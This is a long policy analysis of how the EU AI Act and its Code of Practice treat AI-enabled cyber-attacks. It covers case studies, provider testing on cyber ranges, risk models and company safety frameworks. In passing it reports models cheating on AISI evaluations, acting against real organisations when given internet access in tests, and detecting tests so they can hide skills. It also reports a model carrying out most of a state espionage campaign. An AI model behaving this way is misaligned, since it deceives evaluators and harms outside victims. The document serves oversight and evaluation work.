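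Elsewhere, the Code uses figures to define the outside attackers that a signatory's own security must withstand. It describes a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code could have defined "sophisticated" in a similar way, perhaps as an attack that would normally require such a team. This would have made the entry more predictable without excluding attacks that fall just short of a damage threshold. The AI Office could still offer such a benchmark in guidance.

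### Does everyone agree that the Act covers cyber-attacks?

The Commission has repeated its broad reading since the action plan. Its announcement that enforcement had begun, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026), listed cyber offence among the risks of large-scale harm that providers must address. It said the rules also address "risks to European cybersecurity" and AI acting outside human control, which it described as dangers that had recently drawn public attention. A July press release (European Commission, 2026) called the EU's legal framework fit to deal with cybersecurity in the age of AI. The Commission has an interest in presenting its own law as adequate, so this claim is weaker evidence than its reading of the definition.

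CMS also reads the Act broadly. It sees "little doubt" that Mythos would be a model with systemic risk, citing recital 110's reference to offensive cyber capabilities. The conclusion is probably right, but the argument confuses a model's status, which does not depend on whether it can hack, with the risks its provider must then manage. The recital helps with the latter. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic’s Mythos* also relies on the recital, and credits the legislators with foresight for writing it before such a model existed.

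The main sceptical analysis is *Risk without borders*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. It checks the Act against nine malicious uses of AI and finds that the Act deals extensively with only one, state surveillance and oppression. The Act does not directly cover four others: biological and chemical weapons, deliberately created rogue AIs, autonomous weapons, and the concentration of power. Cyber offence, along with disinformation, abusive content and fraud, is covered partially or indirectly.

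Elcano gives that rating because EU law already made cyber-attacks a crime, whatever tools the attacker uses, and because the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions are mostly about protecting AI systems from attack, so attacks carried out with AI "are left largely outside its scope". Elcano thinks the legislators did this deliberately to avoid duplicating other laws. It accepts this as sensible within the EU but considers it a weakness in a law the EU hoped other countries would copy, because those countries will not adopt all the other EU laws that fill the gaps.

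This is a fair description of most of the Act, but it is wrong about providers of the most advanced models, whose duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks extends to attacks carried out with their models. Elcano mentions that duty when it discusses biological weapons and rogue AIs, but treats it as generic and incidental. Its passage on cyber offence discusses neither recital 110 nor the Code, which make the duty specific.

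Criminal law also leaves open the gap that Article 55 is meant to fill. It punishes an attacker afterwards, if the police can find one, but does not require a laboratory to test its model beforehand. Elcano itself calls the prospect of prosecution a weak deterrent, because AI makes crime easier and more tempting. The Cyber Resilience Act, which Elcano lists as the complementary law, requires makers of software and hardware to build secure products. That protects potential victims but does not limit what an AI model may help an attacker do.

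Elcano makes a stronger point about foreseeability, arguing that "reasonably foreseeable misuse" can mean many different things and that companies will exploit this. OpenAI, for example, argued in court that it was not responsible for the use of ChatGPT for self-harm because this was misuse. The exact phrase comes from the rules on AI systems, but Article 3(65) uses a similar one, "reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Providers would now find it hard to argue that cyber-attacks were unforeseeable, since laboratories test their own models for hacking ability and publish warnings about the results. A provider could more plausibly claim that it did not foresee a particular method of attack.

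Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that José Cepeda, a Spanish Socialist MEP, warned in a debate about Mythos that the Act does not cover systems for military use. The Act does exclude AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army's own hacking tool can fall outside it. But the exclusion does not change the duties of a company that sells a general-purpose model to the public. If a foreign army could use that model to attack a European power grid, the company must include that possibility in its assessment.

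## Which kinds of attack would count, and which would not?

Article 3(65) defines a risk, so an attack that has already happened cannot be a systemic risk. It can be evidence of one, and a provider may then have to plan for similar attacks in the EU. How far the Code requires such planning depends on how strictly one reads its entry on cyber offence. On the narrow reading, the attackers must have needed the model, and a single attack must hit many targets with advanced techniques. On the broad reading, material help from the model and severe effects are enough, and the advanced techniques can come from the model itself.

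### Espionage and critical infrastructure

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed a largely automated spying campaign. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack* that a Chinese state-sponsored group posed as a security firm testing defences and used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations worldwide, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

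The campaign probably does not count on the narrow reading, because a state-backed group presumably has its own hackers and could have attacked the same organisations without Claude, only more slowly. It counts on the broad reading, because Claude replaced most of the human work. The answer depends on how "enabling" is read, and the broad reading is the better one.

The term "large-scale" is a bigger obstacle. Thirty targets are not many, and spying does not stop anyone from trading. But a provider has to assess what could happen next, and when a model carries out most of an attack, attackers need fewer skilled people for each extra target. A similar campaign against several hundred European manufacturers could cause large losses in the single market through stolen designs.

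Anthropic called the operation "highly sophisticated", but that description does not settle the legal question, and a laboratory whose safeguards have failed has some interest in describing the attacker as formidable. A later, more useful analysis by Anthropic covers 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The company concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. On that view, an attack can be sophisticated because of how it was organised, even if every step is ordinary. However, the sample contains only people Anthropic caught, so it may miss the most careful ones.

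The FBI's warning of 5 December 2026 concerns attacks on more obviously important targets. In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the bureau reported that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organisations around the world, in several critical infrastructure sectors, since at least October. (A presidential order requires the FBI to call AI "super intelligence".) Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not name the attackers or the American agencies they had targeted.

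These campaigns count on the broad reading but are doubtful on the narrow one, because the FBI did not establish that any single attack was large-scale or that the attackers needed AI. Much depends on the meaning of "critical systems", since an organisation in a critical sector also has many systems that are not critical.

On 22 October 2026, the European Commission detected an attack that its spokesperson called an "AI-generated cybercampaign" (quoted in Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*). The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). Although the Commission enforces Chapter V, disruption to its personnel systems would hardly have a significant impact on the Union market, whereas losing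 the control systems of a large electricity grid for ten days would.

The FBI's warning is still evidence of a systemic risk. Martin reports that the bureau had already warned in November of intrusions that went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. An attacker with such access to a power company may be able to do much worse than copy files. The Code also lists speed among the characteristics that contribute to systemic risk.

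### Many simple attacks

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a different pattern on 24 November 2026 in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it linked to "agentic offensive frameworks", software for testing defences that attackers had repurposed. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

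The narrow reading excludes these attacks and the broad one includes them. The choice between them depends on what "sophisticated" means, and the NCSC's post partly supports each reading. The agency wrote that the individual tools gave attackers "no new capability", but also that the frameworks all contributed to "an uplift in capability". These statements are compatible because attackers who can try many more targets quickly are more capable even if each tool is no better than before.

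One possible test is whether people working without AI would need a team like the ten professionals in the Code's security rules to carry out the attack. The espionage campaign would count, because running operations against 30 organisations at once plausibly takes such a team. The NCSC's example of getting into one company through a forgotten key would not count, because it doesn't require a team of that kind. Most of the attacks in the British report, considered individually, therefore probably fall outside the entry.

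Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first half of October 2026, against 303 in the whole of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is a rise from about 10 a day to about 55. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the recent attacks as "powered by AI tools", but the regulator's figures do not separate those attacks from the rest.

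On the narrow reading, the Japanese cases do not count, because many breach reports do not amount to a large-scale sophisticated attack. They do not count directly on the broad reading either, because the Act requires an impact on the "Union market", and breaches that harm only people and firms in Japan have no such impact. But most of the same models are also available in Europe, so a provider should treat the surge as a warning and ask whether its own model could contribute to a similar one in the EU.

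A wave of attacks can also include some very large ones. Between April and mid-October, the breaches exposed the data of about 260 million people, counting people once for each incident that affected them. Six of the 2,094 incidents affected more than 10 million people each, so together they made up at least 60 million of the total, or nearly a quarter. A single breach of that size in the EU could be large-scale by itself.

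### One hospital, and a million emails

Suppose a criminal uses a leading model to attack one hospital with ransomware, malicious software that locks the victim's files until it pays. The hospital cancels operations for two weeks and a patient dies. On the narrow reading of "large-scale" in the Code, this is not cyber offence, because there is only one target. On the broad reading, the effects are severe, but the attack would still not count, because one hospital's troubles rarely have the "significant impact" on the Union market that the Act requires.

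A provider still cannot ignore hospitals. A model that can help lock one hospital's files can probably help lock another's, and the provider has to assess that wider risk. The result would also be different if the criminal attacked a company that runs patient records for 300 hospitals, because an attack on that single target could easily have large-scale effects.

Phishing is the use of messages that seem to come from a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money. Suppose criminals use a model to send millions of such messages in fluent Estonian, Greek and Portuguese, and deceive many people who would have noticed a clumsy translation. Whether this campaign belongs in the cyber offence entry depends on the meaning of "sophisticated". The narrow reading excludes it because fluent writing is not an advanced hacking technique. The broad reading could include it if the model also chose the victims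 and adapted each message to them.

The Code's entry on harmful manipulation may fit better. It covers "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, including by deception and personalised targeting. A model that chats with each victim for a week before asking for money comes close to this. One identical email sent to a million people is a weaker case. The word "strategic" may also require a more ambitious aim than theft.

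Whichever entry applies, phishing does not easily meet the Act's requirement that a systemic risk be "specific to" the capabilities of leading models, because many ordinary models can write a convincing email in Portuguese. The link is stronger if only leading models can write well in smaller languages or sustain a long deception, which a provider could test.

### Do small attacks add up?

*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expects an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Horne attributes this to attackers now being able to find and exploit old weaknesses at scale, rather than to new kinds of attack. If he is right, much of the harm may come from large numbers of simple attacks, and a provider that judged each one separately would find no systemic risk.

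The Act favours adding them up. Its definition of risk does not tie probability or severity to a single event. Suppose a model raises the number of successful attacks on small European firms from 10,000 to 30,000 a year, at an average cost of €50,000 each. The extra harm is:

20,000 × €50,000 = €1 billion a year

A 1% yearly chance of one attack costing €100 billion has the same expected cost:

0.01 × €100 billion = €1 billion a year

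It would be strange if only the catastrophe could be a systemic risk, when the smaller attacks are almost certain to happen. A provider may still reasonably worry more about the catastrophe. But the condition that the harm can spread "at scale across the value chain" fits the smaller attacks at least as well, because they come from many users of the model and of products built on it.

Other parts of the Code also support this reading. The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, lists a model's scalability, its number of users, and the potential number of malicious actors among the sources of systemic risk. This is not conclusive, because more attackers also make a single catastrophe more likely. For risk assessment, the glossary defines "model" as all the versions that "in aggregate" constitute the risk, which stops a signatory from dividing a risk among versions until each part looks harmless.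 That rule is about versions rather than attacks, but the same reasoning applies to attacks.

The entry on cyber offence is narrower. "Large-scale" and "sophisticated" describe the attacks themselves, so ten thousand simple break-ins by unconnected criminals do not count as one sophisticated attack. A coordinated campaign can reasonably count as a single attack, but using the same tool does not make attackers coordinated. For example, criminals and state-sponsored groups both use ARTEX, an open-source hacking framework that the FBI names in its warning, but they may have no other connection.

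Under Article 3(65), a provider should assess the total effect of attacks, but under the Code's entry it can assess each attack or campaign separately. It must deal with risks outside that entry through the open route, where it decides for itself whether a risk is systemic. This is awkward because the British warnings of late 2026 are mainly about simple attacks.

Harms that aren't linked to a model's high-impact capabilities don't count towards systemic risk, however large their total. Without this requirement, adding harms up would have no obvious limit, since a popular model contributes to countless small harms, such as cheating in school.

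Dividing the total among providers is harder. If attackers spread the 20,000 extra attacks evenly across ten companies' models, each company's share is €100 million. Each can argue that its own contribution is not significant, and that the criminals would switch to a competitor if it withdrew its model. The Code refers to risks "stemming from" a signatory's own models, which supports assessing each provider separately. Article 55 refers to "models" in the plural, which leaves some room for considering their combined effect, although the plural may only be drafting style. The better approach is for a provider to consider the combined risk when deciding whether it is systemic, and its own model's contribution when deciding what to do about it. Otherwise the combined risk could grow with every new provider while each provider reported only a small risk.

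### What if the attackers use open models?

The NCSC attributed the low cost of the recent attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets software use a model on its provider's servers, so a customer of an illegal reseller may be using a leading model. According to Martin, ARTEX runs on commercial models. The developer of such a model cannot disregard these attacks, because the Code's glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory "or other actors" and does not require those actors to have permission.

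A successful attack by a criminal using a free open-weight model is a harder case, because it shows that the leading models are not the only cause of the risk. If "specific to" meant "caused only by", the risk would stay systemic only if the bar were fixed and the open model had passed it. In a July 2025 statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted the Safety and Security Chapter gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of the most advanced models on the EU market. An open model that matched o3 at the end of 2026 would clear a bar fixed in July 2025 but could be well below one that rises with the most advanced models.

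On the better reading, the risk stays systemic as long as the leading models make it appreciably worse, and that may depend on the target. A cheap model may do nearly as well as the best one against a company that has left a key exposed, but fail against a well-defended network where a leading model may succeed. A provider should therefore assess these risks separately, because the first may stop being specific to high-impact capabilities while the second remains so. According to the NCSC, good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, which suggests that the British wave consists mostly of attacks of the first kind.

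But that conclusion needs testing, because even against weak targets, a leading model might find twice as many openings or do the work at a tenth of the cost. Researchers could run the same simulated attacks with a cheap open model and a leading one and compare success rates, speed and costs. If the results were about the same, the leading model's provider would have a good argument that this risk was not systemic. The provider should not be able to rely merely on the fact that criminals also use open models.

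If the open model counts as one with systemic risk, its maker has its own duty to assess the risk of cyber-attacks. But Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is not on the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code, and neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the Code does not oblige any of the three to treat cyber offence as a systemic risk.

### What other EU law covers

Other EU laws still apply to attacks that the AI Act does not reach. Directive 2013/40/EU, on attacks against information systems, requires member states to criminalise illegal access to computer systems and deliberate interference with them, whether or not the attacker uses AI. The NIS2 Directive applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health, which must manage their cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. The Cyber Resilience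 Act requires manufacturers to make their products secure and to deal with flaws found after sale.

On the two readings of the Code's entry on cyber offence, and with the Act's own conditions in mind, the six cases come out like this:

| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Probably not | Yes | "enabling", "large-scale" |
| Rise in attacks seen by the NCSC | No | Yes, in aggregate | "sophisticated" |
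| Breach reports in Japan | No | Only as evidence of a similar risk in the EU | "Union market" |
| Campaigns in the FBI's warning | Doubtful | Yes | "critical systems" |
| Ransomware at one hospital | No | Not by itself | "large-scale", "significant impact" |
| Mass phishing in local languages | No | Possibly, or as harmful manipulation | "sophisticated", "specific to" |

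## How must providers assess the risk of cyber-attacks?

A signatory to the Code must assess how much its model adds to the risk of serious cyber-attacks, then decide whether that risk is acceptable. Commitments 2 to 4 of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter set out the steps in detail but let signatories decide what level of risk is unacceptable, so the Code contains no numerical threshold. Companies that have not signed must design their own procedure.

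Suppose a hypothetical company is about to release Model A, which can write software, run programs and work on one task for days. During development, the company should already have run quick, mostly automated tests at "trigger points" it chose, such as a certain amount of training compute. Before placing Model A on the market, it must complete the full procedure, but it can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate for the risk.

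### Scenarios and background information

The company first writes scenarios for how the harm could happen (Measure 2.2). Samwald and colleagues require only that their number and detail be "appropriate". In one scenario, a criminal gang might use Model A to break into a supplier of hospital software and lock the records of its 300 customers. In another, a state-backed group that already has skilled hackers might use the model to reach the control systems of an electricity grid faster. In a third, Model A might break into an outside company to finish a task, with no human attacker involved.

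The choice of scenarios affects later testing, because testers must match the skills of the attackers in those scenarios. A company that considered only novice attackers could therefore justify weak tests.

The company then gathers evidence that does not depend on Model A, such as incident reports, published research, forecasts, expert opinion and the abilities of other models on the market (Measure 3.1). For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of hacking task that leading models can complete by themselves with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI calculated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, whereas three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The length grows almost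 sixfold in a year at the faster rate and less than threefold at the slower one. Newer models then exceeded even the faster projection.

### What Appendix 3 requires of the tests

Model A's testers must use methods that are at least state of the art, and some of their testing must be open-ended, so a fixed set of questions would not be enough (Measure 3.2). The Code's examples of methods include benchmarks, simulations and "human uplift studies", in which researchers compare people who have the model with people who do not. Appendix 3 requires results to be accurate within the test, informative about the model's behaviour outside it, and reproducible.

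The most demanding standard is probably the one on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails with a simple prompt may succeed with better tools, more computing time or a little extra training. Signatories must minimise the risk of missing such abilities, and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by doing badly on purpose. They must at least match the performance that the attackers in their scenarios could get from the model, and test it with the kind of tools that customers are likely to connect to it.

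The Code's security rules describe attackers who can spend up to €1 million on one operation. If a scenario includes such a group, a test that stops each run after a few euros' worth of computing will understate what the group could do. AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing changes both the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practice with the Code and reports that at least one had begun to use flexible limits in its cyber tests.

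Where appropriate, testers must also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that its developer never trained to refuse requests. Tests on the public version would partly measure how often Model A refuses. If criminals then got round the refusals, they could use skills that nobody had measured. The company tests its safeguards separately by deliberately attacking them, and it tests them in more depth the more its decision relies on them (Appendix 3.3).

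The testing team needs expertise in both AI evaluation and hacking. Its members might, for example, have a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods, which includes the time to design or adapt the tests, run them, fix errors and study the results. This is reasonable for running an existing test, but building a new one can take much longer.

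Appendix 3.5 also requires the company to use independent evaluators, who must have no financial, operational or management dependence on it. There are two exceptions. The first is for a "similarly safe or safer" model, subject to separate conditions. The second applies when the company looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint any. It may then proceed without them, but must count their absence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company itself judges whether applicants are "adequately qualified", which weakens the requirement, although refusing to appoint a body with an obvious record in cyber testing would be hard to defend.

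### How testers measure hacking ability now

The simplest common test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines.

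AISI therefore builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. The April test used a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the test showed little about its ability to attack machinery.

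OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A later version of Mythos Preview then completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, with only ten attempts each time.

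AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, unlike the earlier ranges, its network has no intentionally planted route to compromise. The UK's cybersecurity agency helped review the design. Each model began on a computer that had hacking tools and access to the network, but it had no login details for the company's main systems. Its goal was to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the research department's Windows machines.

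| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence, but not proof, that a model will always succeed. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. How the models worked may matter more than their score. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

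The test conditions helped the models in several ways. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could do with them. Turning the safeguards off is appropriate for measuring skill under the Code, but other conditions limit what the result shows. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range had automated protection on its computers but no security staff and no AI system responding to intrusions. AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software had no security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.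 The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a hardened network than of whether they can get into one.

However, the models might have done better with a human expert steering them, better supporting software or a larger budget. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, although the Code's entry on cyber offence is largely about that.

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, uses real software and hardware in its FrontierCyber test suite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, against 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite". So GPT-6 Astra can succeed in every completed run of one demanding test and still fail the hardest part of another. A company that reported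 only one of the two tests would give the AI Office a misleading picture.

### What the tests can miss

The most obvious limit of the range is that it has no live defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy lasted 15 hours, during which an alert security team might notice the intruder and cut it off. The range can't show how often that would happen. The lack of defenders matters less for the many small firms that have nobody watching their networks at night.

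Another problem is that tests become too easy as models improve. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the scores of OpenAI's models on one capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reported that GPT-6 Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark. Once a model gets everything right, the test shows only its minimum ability and cannot distinguish it from a much stronger model. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the first models to beat it did so the first time AISI tested them.

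AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds an answer by a shortcut may score well without having the skill the test was meant to measure. As a partial remedy, the Code's glossary suggests inspecting records of what the model did as well as its final score.

More realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the models used it to act against real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest tests, and resumed most of its work only after it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Providers face the same trade-off between realism and safety. The Code helps by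 letting them document how a test differs from real-world conditions to show how far its results carry over.

Finally, the model may detect that it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often detect tests and may then behave as evaluators expect. The effect depends on what the company wants to learn. A low score for hacking skill would be unreliable, because a model that detects a test could hide the skill, but a high score would still be good evidence that the skill exists. Good behaviour in hundreds of tests is weak evidence that Model A would not attack an outsider without instructions if it recognised them all as tests. Equally, a model that attacks a simulated victim may have recognised that the attack would do no real harm.

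### From test results to an estimate

The company next connects its evidence to its scenarios through risk modelling (Measure 3.3). It maps the steps an attacker would have to take and identifies where Model A makes a difference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that several AI companies already do this for cyber-attacks and call it "threat modelling". The company must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4), using numbers, words such as "moderate" or "critical", or both.

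Numbers make the assumptions easier to see. A simple model of the first scenario, attacks by criminal gangs, could be:

expected damage per year = capable groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per successful attack

All the figures below are invented.

Before Model A: 50 × 2 × 1% × €200 million = €200 million a year

With Model A: 200 × 4 × 2% × €200 million = €3.2 billion a year

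The number of successful attacks rises from one a year to 16. Without safeguards, Model A therefore adds €3 billion a year. If safeguards remove 90% of that increase, €300 million remains, and the total is €500 million. The €300 million is the better measure of the risk "stemming from the model", because the original €200 million would exist anyway.

The tests support some of these inputs much better than others:

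| Input | Before | With Model A | What the evidence can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | 50 | 200 | Uplift studies can show whether less skilled people can now carry out an attack. How many would want to is a guess. |
| Attempts per group each year | 2 | 4 | Ranges measure the time and cost of an attack. How criminals would use the savings is a guess. |
| Chance of success | 1% | 2% | Ranges give the best evidence, but only for simulated networks, mostly without defenders. |
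| Damage per successful attack | €200 million | €200 million | Past incidents give a rough figure, but very large attacks are rare. Tests of the model add little. |
| Increase removed by safeguards | – | 90% | Adversarial tests measure how often safeguards fail. How far criminals would persist, or switch to another model, is a guess. |

The company cannot take even the chance of success directly from results on a cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy does not mean that a gang using it would succeed every time against a real hospital supplier. The company has to adjust the figure for live defenders, different networks and safeguards, and each adjustment is partly a judgement.

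Errors in the inputs multiply. If the company has overestimated each of the first three inputs with Model A by a factor of two, the correct figures are 100 groups, 2 attempts and 1%, and the damage before safeguards is €400 million. If it has underestimated them all by the same factor, the correct figures are 400 groups, 8 attempts and 4%, and the damage is €25.6 billion, 64 times as much. To reflect this uncertainty, the estimate should be a range, probably a wide one.

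A filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests does not necessarily remove 90% of the harm, because an attacker can try again. If each try has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A long attack is harder because it needs many successful requests, and the company may close the account after repeated attempts. Even so, the risk estimate depends on how much harm the filter prevents, which is harder to measure than the share of requests it blocks.

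Despite these weaknesses, the calculation is more useful than just rating the risk "moderate". An outsider can see that the result depends heavily on the increase from 50 groups to 200, and can ask for the reasons behind it. The company could also use the formula to account for benefits, for example by lowering the chance of success if Model A helps defenders fix their software before an attack. It would need evidence that defenders fix the flaws Model A helps them find.

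### Tiers, safety margin and the decision to release

An estimate is only useful if the company has decided in advance what it will accept. For cyber offence it does this with its systemic risk tiers (Measure 4.1), at least one of which must be above anything the model has reached. The tiers may take account of risk estimates as well as capabilities. A simple set for Model A might be:

1. The model can take over a small network with few defences.
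2. The model can take over a hardened network that has no live defenders.
3. The model can take over a hardened network while defenders try to stop it.

The company must then explain and justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It does this in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes its risk management. For example, it might accept tier 2 only with specified safeguards, and tier 3 only for vetted customers. It must also consider the model's "overall systemic risk", though the Code has no method for adding the risk of cyber-attacks to other risks, such as the risk of biological attacks.

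The decision must include a safety margin for what the company may have got wrong. The Code mentions improvements in capability after the assessment, inadequate elicitation, and safeguards that attackers get round. In the worked example, suppose the company suspects that its tests missed half of Model A's skill, so it uses a 4% chance of success instead of 2%. The damage without safeguards becomes €6.4 billion. If safeguards remove 90% of the increase, the total is €820 million, up from €500 million. If the company also assumes that they remove only 80%, the total is €1.44 billion, almost three times the original figure.

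Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or foreseeably soon will not be, it must make them acceptable before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the release, or withdrawing a model already on sale. It must then repeat the assessment. The rule covers development and internal use, so a company cannot avoid it by not releasing a dangerous model. But the company itself writes the standard for acceptable risk, and if that standard is lenient enough, the rule will never stop a model.

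### The companies' own cyber tiers

Large AI companies had safety frameworks with capability levels before the Code existed. The frameworks differ considerably in their treatment of cyber-attacks:

| Company | Cyber tiers | What the top tier describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical | A model that can attack hardened targets without human help |
| Google | One "critical capability level" for cyber, in the version of September 2025 | A model that helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
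| Anthropic | None in its main policy as of May 2025, which listed cyber operations as a subject for investigation | – |

A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can find unknown flaws and write working exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. It meets the definition of High, the tier below, if it removes the bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks by automating them. These definitions describe what a model can do, as the Code requires, and Zero Energy is a fairly direct test of the second criterion for Critical. AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached Critical.

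Google defines its tier by harm, so applying it requires something like the worked estimate above, including the guesses. This makes the tier harder to measure but closer to the law, since Article 3(65) is also about effects. Google also sets lower "alert thresholds" so that it has warning before a model reaches the tier, which is one way to build in a safety margin.

Anthropic has changed its approach most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy paired levels of capability with required protections, and committed it to pause development if it could not put those protections in place in time. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and covers the old safety levels in an appendix. The 2025 policy had no cyber tier, but the separate framework that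 the company published in December 2025 for California's law covers cyber offence and has capability tiers. A signatory can likewise write a separate document for the EU, so the AI Office may not be examining its best-known policy.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, called the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also warned that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it could automate their work, so tiers based on automation could miss the danger. This second criticism still holds, since AISI's tests of the Astra models did not measure help to humans either. The criticism of the Critical threshold now looks weaker, because GPT-6 Astra reached it within about a year and a half.

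OpenAI released the model anyway, after testing its safeguards more heavily for the release. The Code allows this, since reaching a tier need not stop a release. But the Code also requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, and OpenAI's published scale had none above Critical. To comply, OpenAI needs to add a higher tier, either in a new framework or in the one it gives the AI Office. It was already rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

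Letting companies define the tiers has advantages. They know their models best, and a tier fixed by regulators in 2025 would probably have referred to tests that every leading model now passes. The risk is that a company could loosen a tier's definition when a model is close to reaching it. Frequent revision makes this harder for outsiders to detect. Anthropic (2026) lists versions 3.0 to 3.3 of its policy between February and May 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July. Some of these changes may have made the policy stricter or clearer.

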